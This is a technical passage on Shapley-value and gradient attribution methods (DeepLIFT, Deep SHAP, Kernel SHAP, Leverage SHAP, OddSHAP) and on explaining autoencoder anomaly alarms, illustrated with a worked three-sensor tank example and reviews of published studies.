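DeepLIFT avoids the zeros at (1, 1) by also running the network on the reference. For each unit, it computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the sum inside the unit falls from 1 to −2, a change of −3, and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is 1/3. DeepLIFT then multiplies back along each connection, as the chain rule does for derivatives:

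savings: (−1) · 1/3 · (−1) · 1 = 1/3

income: (−1) · 1/3 · (−2) · 1 = 2/3

The factors are the unit's weight in the score, the multiplier, the input's weight in the unit, and the input's distance from the reference.

Lundberg and Lee considered DeepLIFT's rules for single components sensible but somewhat arbitrary. Their Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for each component instead and turns them into multipliers:

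m = φ / (y − E[y])

Here y is an input to the component, E[y] is its reference value and φ is its Shapley value within that component. The change affects components such as max pooling, but for a weighted sum or a unit with a single input, the multipliers are the same as DeepLIFT's. Deep SHAP therefore also gives (1/3, 2/3) for the loan applicant, while the exact SHAP values are (1/2, 1/2).

The gap comes from the way Deep SHAP combines the components. Its values for the sum and for the unit are each exact. But it uses one multiplier for the whole change in the unit, which replaces max(0, s) with a straight line from s = 1 to s = −2. In effect, it explains the linear score x1/3 + 2·x2/3. This score is right at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but gives 1/3 at (1, 0) and 2/3 at (0, 1), where the true score is 1. The exact SHAP values depend on the scores at these two points. The assumption of independent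 features does not contribute to the gap, because there is only one reference.

Expected gradients extend integrated gradients to a background set:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − r_i) · ∂f/∂x_i at r + α(x − r) ]

For each draw, the program picks a random background row r and a random α between 0 and 1, and computes one gradient. With (0, 0) as the only background row, the average is (1/3, 2/3), as for integrated gradients. With (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) as the background, expected gradients give about (0.22, 0.53), whereas the exact SHAP values are 3/8 each. Both pairs add up to 0.75. With a finite number of draws, the sum of the estimates generally differs from this total, and the size of the gap gives some indication of the sampling error.

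| Method | Savings and income at (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | 1/2, 1/2 | All coalitions |
| Kernel SHAP, permutation sampling | Approach 1/2, 1/2 | Hundreds or thousands of coalitions |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0, 0 | One backward pass |
| DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP | 1/3, 2/3 | One backward pass |
| Expected gradients | Approach 1/3, 2/3 | One backward pass per draw |

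More computing time brings Kernel SHAP estimates closer to the exact SHAP values, but it cannot eliminate the difference for Deep SHAP or expected gradients. An analyst who uses either of these faster methods can check the results against Kernel SHAP, run with a large budget on a few predictions. If the results differ a lot, the analyst should not report the faster values as SHAP values without noting the difference.

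### Grouping pixels and words

A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many for a sample of coalitions to give each one a useful value. Analysts usually group the pixels into larger regions and switch each region on or off as a unit. A four-by-four grid produces 16 patches and 65,536 coalitions, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. The explanation is less detailed, because two objects in the same patch share a single value.

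Grouping can also change the attributions of features outside the group. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains at least one of three words and 0 otherwise, and the text being explained contains all three. If the words are treated as separate features, each gets 1/3. If the analyst joins two of them into a phrase, the phrase gets 1/2 and the remaining word's attribution rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

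The SHAP library can also group features automatically by clustering correlated ones. It then restricts the coalitions to fit the clusters and returns Owen values, a variant of Shapley values in which the output is divided first among groups and then within each group. If two of the three words form a cluster, they get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. A chart of Owen values should state which clustering was used.

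Leaving out large coalitions also reduces the computation. *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that considers only coalitions of up to k features. For 30 features and k = 3, that leaves 4,526 coalitions. The paper's rationale is that larger coalitions have less impact on the Shapley value, which is doubtful because Shapley's formula gives every size of coalition the same total weight. With k = 1, the loan applicant's two inputs get a full point each, which together is twice the actual rise in the score.

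In their newer methods, Ferrettini and colleagues use correlations in the data to choose which groups of features to examine. They report shorter computing times than SHAP with acceptable accuracy. This approach is reliable only if the model combines correlated features, and a network may just as well combine uncorrelated ones.

### Estimators from 2024 to 2026

Musco and Witter improved Kernel SHAP with Leverage SHAP, which draws coalitions according to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. They proved that a coalition's score is 1/C(M, |S|), so the program can pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, coalitions with one feature present or one missing make up 7% of the draws, compared with 26% in Kernel SHAP.

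Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP. That is about the same improvement as doubling the number of sampled coalitions, if squared error is inversely proportional to that number. On crime data with 101 features and ten coalitions per feature, Leverage SHAP's typical error was about 12% of the overall size of the attributions, compared with about 15% for Kernel SHAP. Musco and Witter also proved an error bound that holds when the number of coalitions grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of features. The bound is weaker for models with strong interactions, where a linear function fits the coalition values badly.

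Regression-adjusted sampling goes further by replacing the linear function with a better approximation. The program fits a simple model g to the sampled coalition values, computes the Shapley values of g exactly, and uses sampling only for what g misses:

φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g)

If g fits well, the remainder is small and so is its sampling error. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) used ensembles of decision trees for g. With 40 coalitions per feature, the average squared error was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than for Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP.

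These averages may not hold for neural networks. For datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained random forests, which favour an approximation by trees because they consist of trees themselves. They used neural networks for the smaller datasets, where the gains varied. The tree version's error was about 30 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on census data, but about 1.5 times higher on real-estate data, where both errors were tiny. With very few samples, the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP.

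Two papers from 2026 explain why paired sampling works so well. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, fit a polynomial that includes interactions, and prove that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a fit with all pairwise interactions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the general reason. Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition and its complement S̄:

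v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(S̄)] / 2

The rest of v has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so a feature's contribution to it in any order cancels its contribution in the reverse order. For the loan applicant, v_odd is −1/2 with no features, 0 with either one and 1/2 with both, which again gives each feature 1/2. The OddSHAP estimator models only v_odd.

Their benchmark includes two neural networks for which they could compute the exact values. One is a language model that classifies film reviews of 14 word pieces, and the other is a vision transformer whose input they divided into 16 patches.

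| Estimator | Review classifier, 1,440 of 16,384 coalitions | Vision transformer, 1,705 of 65,536 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Regression-adjusted sampling | 3.1 | 1.0 |

*Mean squared error of the attributions, in units of 0.00001.*

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, but regression-adjusted sampling was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks. A competing method that assumes no interactions among five or more features did very well on several tree models but worse than permutation sampling on both networks. Interactions of that size evidently matter in networks, so a good result on trees is weak evidence that an estimator will work well on networks.

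Long inputs to language models are harder to explain, since each coalition requires a full run of a large model. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods for interactions managed about 20. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for those. On long texts, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a single number. This comparison did not test how accurately it estimates Shapley values.

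Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), fits decision trees to the sampled outputs. According to Witter and colleagues, it performs better than Kernel SHAP with up to five coalitions per feature but worse with more. Five per feature is a realistic limit for long inputs, since it already means 5,000 model runs for a text of 1,000 sentences.

A language model that samples its words at random can return different answers for the same coalition. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that a version of the calculation that caches results satisfies the symmetry and dummy axioms. Caching keeps the values consistent within one explanation, but a second run may store different answers, so repeating the calculation is still worthwhile.

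### What the software does by default

Most of the newer estimators require separate code. In the SHAP library, the general interface shap.Explainer chooses an algorithm based on the type of model and how missing features are filled in. Its options include exact calculation, permutation sampling and a method for deep networks, but not Kernel SHAP, which has its own class. Two analysts who both write "we used SHAP" may therefore have used different estimators. The type of object that shap.Explainer returns shows which algorithm it chose.

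For M features, the Kernel SHAP class in SHAP has a default limit of 2M + 2,048 coalitions, as do Seldon's *KernelSHAP* and RAPIDS's GPU version. This covers every coalition for up to 11 features, about half of them for 12, and almost none for 30. SHAP also selects a penalty on the coefficients automatically unless the user turns it off, although the documentation marks this setting as deprecated. The R function *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with paired sampling for more.

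The library version can matter too. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on 28 May, corrected how permutation sampling calculates its budget. It also logs a message when the library uses only a sample of the background rows the user supplied. An analyst with an older version should check how many rows the library used, because a caption that lists 1,000 background rows may otherwise be wrong.

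## Explaining an anomaly flagged by an autoencoder

Before explaining an alarm from an autoencoder, the analyst has to choose which of its numbers to explain.

Suppose the water in the tank with three thermometers is 3 degrees warmer than usual and sensor 1 is stuck at its usual value. Relative to their usual values, the readings are (0, 3, 3). Their mean is 2, so the autoencoder returns (2, 2, 2). The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to an anomaly score of 6.

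The analyst can report the three errors. SHAP can also divide the total of 6 among the readings, although on this row it assigns the whole score to the two working sensors. Antwarg and colleagues instead explain the reconstructed values of the features with the largest errors. Here, that means explaining why the autoencoder returned 2 for a sensor that read 0.

### Each feature's own error

The raw errors require no extra computation, because the detector has already produced them. They need no reference or sampling, and they add up exactly to the anomaly score.

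*Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses each feature's squared reconstruction error to explain alarms in electrical substations, whose devices exchange short messages in a format called GOOSE. The detector computes one score for sequence features and another for temporal features, and flags a time window if either score exceeds its threshold. Each threshold comes from fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of rare large values, to the largest errors on normal data. The explanation for a flagged window is the list of squared errors. Each feature has a meaning in the message format, so an engineer can look up the feature with the largest error.

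The gradient of the total error often ranks the inputs in a similar order to the squared errors. For the readings (0, 3, 3), the gradient is (−4, 2, 2), twice the difference between each reading and its reconstruction. Unlike the squared errors, it also shows by its signs that raising the first reading or lowering either of the others would reduce the score. In a deep autoencoder the two rankings can differ, because changing one input also changes the reconstruction in complicated ways.

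*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared six such methods on unusual sounds, including the raw error map, gradient saliency and integrated gradients. Its main measure was the F-score, which combines the share of the marked area that is anomalous with the share of the anomaly that is marked. For an ordinary autoencoder, the raw error map scored highest, at 0.55. The highest score overall was 0.63, for a saliency map of a masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of its input. The masked autoencoder scored higher than the ordinary one with all six methods, so the quality of an explanation depends on the detector as well as the method.

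The study also replaced the marked regions with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the error fell. By this measure, the masked autoencoder's error map was the most faithful explanation when only the few most anomalous regions were marked. The test favours the error map, which by definition marks where the input and reconstruction differ most.

A feature with a large numeric range can dominate the total reconstruction error, so engineers usually rescale all features to the same spread before training. Some features are also hard to reconstruct even in normal rows, so an error of 4 means little if that feature's usual error is 3.5. Dividing each error by the feature's average error on normal data corrects for this, but the results no longer add up to the anomaly score.

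A list of reconstruction errors also doesn't explain them. In the tank example, it shows that sensor 1's reading differs from its reconstruction, but not which readings led the autoencoder to reconstruct it as 2.

### The two-step method

Antwarg and colleagues use the errors to find the suspicious features, then use SHAP to find the readings behind each reconstruction. The procedure is:

1. Compute the squared error of every feature and sort the features from largest to smallest.
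2. Keep the top features until they make up a chosen share of the total error. Their display uses 80%.
3. For each feature kept, run Kernel SHAP, the sampling regression described earlier, with that feature's reconstructed value as the output.
4. Sort the attributions into those that push the reconstruction away from the recorded value, called contributing, and those that pull it back, called offsetting.

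The last step depends on which side of the recorded value the reconstruction lies.

| Recorded value | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Below the reconstruction | Contributing | Offsetting |
| Above the reconstruction | Offsetting | Contributing |

For the readings (0, 3, 3), sensor 1 has the largest error, 4 out of 6. Its reconstruction is (x1 + x2 + x3)/3. This is a linear function and each sensor averages 0, so each reading's SHAP value is a third of the reading:

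φ = (0, 1, 1)

The SHAP values add up to 2, the difference between the reconstruction, 2, and the average reconstruction, 0. The recorded value, 0, is below the reconstruction, so the two positive SHAP values contribute to the anomaly. Sensor 1 is anomalous because sensors 2 and 3 imply a higher value than it recorded.

This explanation is more useful to a technician than the error alone because it identifies both the sensor to inspect and the readings that conflict with it. It does not prove that sensor 1 is broken, because a jet of hot water reaching only sensors 2 and 3 would produce the same readings.

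Sensor 1 accounts for only 67% of the total error, so under the 80% rule the analyst must also keep sensor 2 or sensor 3, which tie. All three outputs are the same mean, so the SHAP values for sensor 2's reconstruction are again (0, 1, 1). But sensor 2 recorded 3, which is above its reconstruction of 2, so both positive values now count as offsetting. The explanation therefore lists nothing that pushed the reconstruction down. Sensor 1's low reading did, but it equals that sensor's average, and SHAP assigns zero to a value that equals the reference.

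If the technician changes the first reading to 3, the row becomes (3, 3, 3) and all three errors disappear. The smaller errors at sensors 2 and 3 were therefore side effects of the first reading and need no explanation of their own.

Explaining several features need not take longer than explaining one, because an autoencoder returns every reconstructed value each time it runs. A program can therefore use the same coalitions and runs to explain all of them.

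### What the original evaluation supports

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method in four ways. In the first, they explained 114 anomalous warranty claims and interviewed four experts about the results. Interviews can show that specialists understand the format and find the explanations plausible. Without a control group, however, the study could not test whether the explanations helped the experts judge the claims better than a plain list of errors or no explanation would have.

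In the second test, the researchers planted 5,000 anomalies in artificial data, so they knew which features the explanations should name. Only 7 explanations were wrong, and enlarging the background set corrected them. This is good evidence that the procedure recovers a simple relation that the autoencoder has learned. It also shows that a background set can be large enough for nearly every row and still too small for a few. An analyst working with real data has no known answers to identify those few, so they should repeat important explanations with a second background sample.

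The third test added features of pure noise and compared how high SHAP and LIME ranked them. SHAP ranked them lower, as a good method should. The test does not evaluate the order of the remaining features, so a method could ignore noise perfectly and still name the wrong sensor.

The fourth test changed the features that each explanation identified and recomputed the anomaly score. If those features make a row unusual, changing them should lower its score. The published version, *Explaining anomalies detected by autoencoders using Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), concludes that its explanations reduce the anomaly score more effectively than those of other methods.

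The credit-card results support a weaker claim, that changing the features SHAP chooses lowers the score slightly more than changing random ones. The score fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with SHAP's features and to 0.0181 with random features. Random features therefore achieved about 90% of the reduction, and SHAP's choice added only 0.0008.

On the KDD data, which records network connections, including attacks, replacing features with their means raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.0006. Because these scores are rounded, the actual rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.0002, but the score certainly did not fall.

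Such a rise can occur even when the explanation identifies the right features. Suppose the tank's readings are (2, 3, 3), with the first sensor slightly too low, and the explanation correctly identifies that sensor. The anomaly score is 0.67. Replacing the faulty reading with its mean of 0 increases the disagreement between the sensors and raises the score to 6. Replacing it with 3, the value implied by the other sensors, lowers the score to 0. The result of a test that uses means therefore depends on the replacement values as well as the explanation.

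### Categorical data and RESHAPE

The two-step method assumes that each feature is one number, but accounting records consist mostly of categories, such as the type of document or the user who entered it. A network usually receives each category through one-hot encoding, as a group of columns in which the column for the actual value holds a 1 and the others hold 0.

Suppose a code can be A, B or C, and an entry has C, so its columns are (0, 0, 1). If the autoencoder returns (0.9, 0.1, 0), the squared errors are 0.81, 0.01 and 1. The two-step method would explain the high output in column A and the low output in column C separately, although the auditor sees a single odd code.

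*RESHAPE* (Müller, Schreyer and colleagues, 2022) solves this by adding up the errors of all columns that belong to the same attribute. In the example, the code has a total error of 1.82. The program then selects the attributes with the largest totals and runs SHAP on each one's error. This can save a lot of reading time, since nine attributes became 704 columns in one of the paper's datasets.

RESHAPE also divides the error among the features, rather than the reconstructed value. For sensor 1 in the row (0, 3, 3), the attributions of the error are (0, 2, 2), which add up to 4. A positive attribution always means that the feature increased the error, so the analyst doesn't need the sign table. However, the attributions no longer show whether the reconstruction was too high or too low. Programmers should follow the paper's wording on this point, because the inequality signs beside it are reversed.

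Grouping also matters for the inputs. If SHAP switches columns on and off separately, it can keep the 1 in column C and copy a 1 into column A from a background row, creating an entry with two codes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids this by treating the encoding as part of the model, so SHAP switches the original attribute and the program encodes the result afterwards. Nine attributes give only 512 coalitions, few enough to evaluate all of them.

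Müller and colleagues compared RESHAPE with Antwarg and colleagues' method, SHAP applied to the total error, and a random ordering of attributes. One test used artificial binary data in which one attribute was always the logical AND of two others, except in the planted anomalies. They scored each ranking of attributes as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant attribute, then averaged the scores. In another test, they gave one attribute of an accounting record or a city payment a value that never occurred elsewhere, and measured how often that attribute ranked near the top of the explanation.

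| What SHAP explains | AND rule: the two inputs | AND rule: the result | Odd value, accounting | Odd value, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed values (Antwarg and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2.94 | 3.41 |
| Error of each attribute (RESHAPE) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 6.61 | 7.37 |
| Total error | 0.43 | 0.81 | 5.25 | 6.21 |
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.16 | 4.11 | 5.15 |

*Higher is better in every column. The last two columns give the area under a curve of hits among the top-ranked attributes.*

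The method of Antwarg and colleagues did worse than a random order at finding the odd value, and the tank example suggests why. The SHAP values for sensor 1's reconstruction are (0, 1, 1), which puts the stuck sensor last, because they show which readings produced the reconstruction. The faulty feature appears in the method's first step, which ranks features by error, but the scores appear to rate only the SHAP lists. The AND test is consistent with this explanation, since the method almost always ranked one of the two inputs first but ranked the result about as a random order would.

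A violation of an AND rule can't always be traced to a single value either. If both inputs are "yes" and the result is "no", changing any one of the three values would make the record satisfy the rule, so a list that begins with the inputs is incomplete but not wrong.

RESHAPE is the better choice for an auditor who wants the odd entry at the top of one list, but the evidence is limited. The odd-value tests covered only 20 anomalies, using five trained networks for each dataset, and the scores varied widely. The comparison also lacks a ranking by raw attribute error, which is RESHAPE's first step. If that ranking alone found the odd value as often, the SHAP calculation would have added nothing to this task.

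RESHAPE was not best on every measure. SHAP on the total error was slightly better at ranking an uninformative attribute low on both datasets. All three SHAP methods ranked that attribute well below where a random order would place it.

### Dividing the total error

Many applications run SHAP directly on the anomaly score, which gives one chart per alarm and avoids having to choose features. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues did this for a simulated steel mill with 42 measurements in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*. They compared SHAP with LIME and with counterfactuals, which search for a small change that would make the row normal. To measure faithfulness, they replaced 20 randomly chosen measurements with baseline values, repeated this 100 times, and correlated the change in the score with the sum of the replaced measurements' attributions.

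SHAP scored highest for every detector they tried. This is unsurprising because the test, like the one with the masked digits, resembles SHAP's own definition. The more practical finding is that reducing the background from 100 rows to 20 shortened the calculation considerably without lowering the faithfulness. A larger background set did remove seven errors for Antwarg and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because an average over many anomalies can stay the same while a few individual explanations change.

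For signals over time, the reference can be a signal's own normal behaviour. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) uses an autoencoder to detect falsified signals in a nuclear reactor. The autoencoder reconstructs ten-second windows of data, and a variant of SHAP measures how much a flagged window's error changes when a signal's baseline behaviour replaces its recorded behaviour. In all six test cases, the error exceeded the threshold during the falsified period, and the SHAP values divided the excess among the signals.

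With very few features, SHAP does not need to sample coalitions. In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) looked for manipulated trading days in an Indian options market. Their autoencoder uses three features: the option's price, its implied volatility (the size of future swings in the underlying index that this price implies), and the speed at which the option's sensitivity to the index changes. Three features form eight coalitions, so with 64 background rows, an exact explanation takes at most 512 model runs.

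The detector flagged 41 of 209 trading days in 2024, including all ten that the regulator had identified. Chen and Hybinette explained 64 rows from each flagged day, 2,624 in total. Price received 40.5% of the absolute attribution, implied volatility 39.0% and speed only 20.5%, even though they had designed the speed feature to capture the manipulation, in which traders push the market up and then let it collapse. An analyst could see from the chart that the detector did not rely mainly on this pattern.

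Chen and Hybinette also asked whether the other 31 flagged days might be undiscovered manipulation. The attribution profiles of those days had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the profile of the regulator's days, where 1 means identical proportions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because profiles made up of only three positive shares tend to be similar. Even a profile of three equal shares would have a similarity of 0.96 to the average for all alerts. They also caution that extreme days in general might share the profile. Explaining some volatile days that the detector did not flag would help to test this.

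Calculating the Shapley values exactly removes the sampling error from the choice of coalitions. The values still depend on the 64 background rows and on the decision to explain the total error, and exact calculation does not make either choice more suitable.

### Surrogate models

Some researchers train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the anomaly score from the inputs, and then explain the surrogate. It is usually a set of decision trees because exact SHAP algorithms for trees are fast. This makes it practical to explain thousands of rows, but the SHAP values describe the trees and not the autoencoder.

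The difference can matter even if the surrogate predicts perfectly. Suppose sensors 2 and 3 agree in every recorded row, and only sensor 1 ever gets stuck. A tree can then predict every score from sensors 1 and 2 alone. Its SHAP value for sensor 3 is 0, although the autoencoder gives sensors 2 and 3 the same weight. The tree would also miss sensor 3's first failure.

In *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders*, De Bonis, De Cicco and colleagues (2025) used a surrogate to sort unusual galaxies. An active galactic nucleus is a bright galaxy centre powered by a black hole, and in an obscured one, dust hides most of the light. The researchers described each object by 37 features, mainly measures of how its brightness varies, and flagged objects whose reconstruction error exceeded the 95th percentile of an unlabelled sample. They then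 trained boosted trees to predict the error and computed SHAP values for the trees.

The detector flagged 38 of 122 obscured nuclei. De Bonis and colleagues grouped these 38 by the feature with the largest SHAP value. In 10 cases that feature was a colour, which could mean unusual dust or a faulty measurement. In the other 28 it described variation in brightness. The researchers judged that 8 of these 28 were physically interesting, 6 probably reflected a poorly fitted model of the variation, and 14 came from gaps in the observations.

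The surrogate worked well for this purpose because an astronomer could check its suggestions against the data without having to trust its trees. For one object, the leading feature was a measure of how likely the estimated period was to be wrong. The estimate was 0.09 days, which was far too short to be realistic because the telescope had observed the object at most once every three days.

The explanation is harder to check for the 24 of 38 objects whose leading feature had an unremarkable value. De Bonis and colleagues suggest that these anomalies may arise from a subtle combination of features. That is possible, since an autoencoder responds to broken relations between features as well as to extreme values, but an error in the surrogate could produce the same pattern.

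SHAP maps are harder to compare between groups when each group has its own surrogate model. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025) trained a separate random forest for each diagnostic group, from healthy people to Alzheimer's patients, to predict an autoencoder's total error from the brightness of brain regions. It then mapped each region's average absolute SHAP value onto a brain scan. Two groups' maps may differ because their forests learned different approximations, even if the autoencoder treats both groups the same way. A single surrogate for all groups would remove this source of difference.

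A surrogate can also learn to predict whether the autoencoder flags an input, instead of predicting the input's anomaly score. According to Müller and colleagues, Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022) used this approach in *XAI in the Audit Domain* to explain an autoencoder for accounting entries. They trained a second neural network on data that the autoencoder had labelled. These labels omit the size of the error, so an entry just above the threshold is treated the same as one far above it. Moving the threshold can also change the explanation, even if the autoencoder stays the same.

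Anyone who uses a surrogate should report how well it predicts the reconstruction errors of rows it was not trained on, with a separate result for the flagged rows. Anomalies are rare, so a surrogate can have a small average error while predicting them badly. Comparing the surrogate's tree explanations with Kernel SHAP explanations of the autoencoder itself is an even better check. For the 38 obscured nuclei, Kernel SHAP with 100 background rows and its default number of coalitions would need about 8 million runs of a small network, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. If the two methods agree on the leading features, the faster tree explanations are probably adequate for the remaining rows.

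## When an anomaly explanation points to the wrong feature

In the row (0, 3, 3), sensor 1 is stuck at its usual value and the anomaly score is 6. With the average row as the reference, SHAP attributes 3 points of the score to each of the two working sensors and none to the stuck one.

### A fault that sits at the average

Sensor 1's reading and its reference are both 0, so switching it on never changes the row. Switching on either of the other two sensors first creates a disagreement and raises the score from 0 to 6. Switching on the remaining one leaves the score at 6, so each of these two sensors gets the average of 6 and 0, which is 3.

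Now suppose the water is 1 degree warmer than usual and sensor 1 reads 3 degrees too high, which gives the row (4, 1, 1). The mean (2), the squared errors (4, 1 and 1) and the score (6) are the same as before. But the SHAP values are now (8, −1, −1), and the largest belongs to the faulty sensor.

The algebra shows why. The anomaly score expands to

L = ⅔·(x1² + x2² + x3²) − ⅔·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3)

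With (0, 0, 0) as the reference, SHAP gives each square to its own sensor and splits each product equally between two sensors. If m is the mean of the three readings, the result is

φ_i = x_i · (x_i − m)

The first factor is the gap between a reading and its long-run average, and the second is the gap between the reading and its reconstruction. Only the second gap makes the row anomalous. Sensor 1 is 2 away from its reconstruction in both rows, but it is 4 away from its average in one row and equal to its average in the other.

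Gradient methods have the same weakness when they multiply the gradient by the input. The gradient alone is (−4, 2, 2), which is largest in magnitude for sensor 1. Gradient times input is (0, 6, 6), and integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0, 0) give (0, 3, 3), the same as SHAP.

A larger background set doesn't help either. If every background row has the form (t, t, t), each row gives feature i the attribution (x_i − t)·(x_i − m). Because t averages 0, averaging over the rows gives the same attributions as before. A reference that fits the current conditions does help. With (3, 3, 3), the row the tank would have produced without the fault, SHAP gives (6, 0, 0). An analyst rarely knows that row, but can look for the normal row closest to the readings, which is (2, 2, 2).

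| Method | Stuck at the average, (0, 3, 3) | Reads too high, (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Gradient | (−4, 2, 2) | (4, −2, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 6, 6) | (16, −2, −2) |
| SHAP, average row as reference | (0, 3, 3) | (8, −1, −1) |
| SHAP, closest normal row as reference | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 1) |

### How error spreads to healthy features

The faulty sensor has the largest squared error in both rows, but a fault in one feature also causes errors in healthy ones, such as the errors of 1 at the two working sensors.

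Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how large this effect can be. PCA keeps the p directions in which normal data vary most and reconstructs each row from those directions alone, as a fully trained linear autoencoder also does. The reconstruction is x′ = Bx for a fixed matrix B, whose diagonal entry B_jj is the fraction of a change in feature j that reappears in that feature's own reconstruction. If a fault shifts feature j in an otherwise perfectly reconstructed row, the share of the total squared error that stays on feature j is

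1 − B_jj

The rest of the error falls on healthy features. Averaged over all d features, the share that stays on the faulty feature is 1 − p/d, where p is the number of directions the model keeps. For the tank, with one direction and three sensors, this is 2/3, which matches the 4 out of 6 above. The share shrinks as the model keeps more directions.

Sometimes a healthy feature has the largest error. Suppose sensor 1 is recorded on a scale that makes its swings three times as large as those of the other two sensors, so normal rows have the form (3t, t, t). Sensor 1 then jumps to 11 while the other two read 0. The closest normal row is (9, 3, 3), so the squared errors are 4, 9 and 9, and the faulty sensor has the smallest. Rescaling the features to the same spread fixes this example but not the general problem.

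Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tested how often the largest reconstruction error falls on the anomalous feature, using normalised data about 2004 car models. He trained PCA with 8 directions on 300 cars described by 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 87 other cars, he replaced one feature at a time with its highest value in the test set. The altered feature had the largest error in only 31.6% of the 957 trials. This low figure is not surprising, because when PCA keeps 8 of 11 directions, an average of 27% of the error stays on the altered feature. In one trial, he altered the weight, but the engine size had the largest error.

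To fix this, he computes Shapley values of the total error with a conditional value function. Probabilistic PCA treats the data as normally distributed, so the conditional expectation has an exact formula and only the feature orders need sampling.

| Altered feature found | Squared errors | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first, value set to maximum | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| In the top three, value set to maximum | 60.5% | 80.1% |
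| Ranked first, value set to minimum | 27.1% | 48.4% |
| In the top three, value set to minimum | 47.1% | 71.0% |

This is a clear improvement, although the top-ranked feature is still wrong more than half the time. Some trials were probably impossible to get right, because the car already had nearly the highest value and so hardly changed.

Takeishi also compared the two explanations on ten public anomaly datasets. For the anomalous rows, the typical correlation between a feature's error and its Shapley value ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, and it was above 0.9 on four datasets. Computing Shapley values therefore often changes the explanation little. The datasets do not record which features caused the anomalies, so the comparison cannot show which explanation was right when they differed.

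### Replacing features by values that minimise the score

Most autoencoders have no formula for the conditional distribution, and estimating it around an anomaly is difficult because few normal rows are nearby. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, avoid estimating it. They keep the readings in a coalition fixed and choose the missing ones to make the row look as normal as possible:

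v(S) = min L(y), with y_S = x_S

The minimum is taken over rows y near the original, so v(S) is the part of the anomaly score that cannot be removed without changing the readings in S.

For the row (0, 3, 3), a single reading is never suspicious, because the other two can be set equal to it. Sensors 2 and 3 together are not suspicious either, because sensor 1 can be set to 3. A coalition of sensor 1 and one of the others has readings of 0 and 3, so the score is 4.5 even when the third sensor is set to its best value, 1.5.

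| Readings kept | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| None, or any one sensor | 0 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Sensors 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 4.5 |
| All three | 6 |

Averaging over the orders gives (3.5, 1.25, 1.25), so sensor 1 now has the largest attribution. The row (4, 1, 1) gets the same values because they depend only on the disagreement between sensors. For the row (11, 0, 0) with the rescaled sensor, where the squared errors were misleading, the method gives about (11.4, 5.3, 5.3), and the faulty sensor again has the largest attribution. Takeishi's conditional values for the row (0, 3, 3) would also be close to (3.5, 1.25, 1.25) if the sensors had very little noise.

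Solving a separate minimisation for every coalition takes too long with many features. Takeishi and Kawahara solve one with no features fixed and one for each feature fixed on its own, then average these solutions to fill in larger coalitions. For 166 features, this takes 167 minimisations. The program needs only the gradient of the anomaly score, so it works for most neural detectors.

The formula has a trap, however. To keep the new values close to the original row, the program adds a penalty to the score:

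(γ / number of missing features) · Σ (y_i − x_i)² / x_i²

The penalty divides by the square of a feature's value, so a feature with a value near 0 can hardly change. For a stuck sensor that reads exactly 0, the penalty is undefined. If the sensor reads 0.01 and γ is 0.01, their usual setting, the penalty keeps the reading almost fixed and the attributions return to roughly (0, 3, 3). Dividing by the feature's normal variance instead would avoid this.

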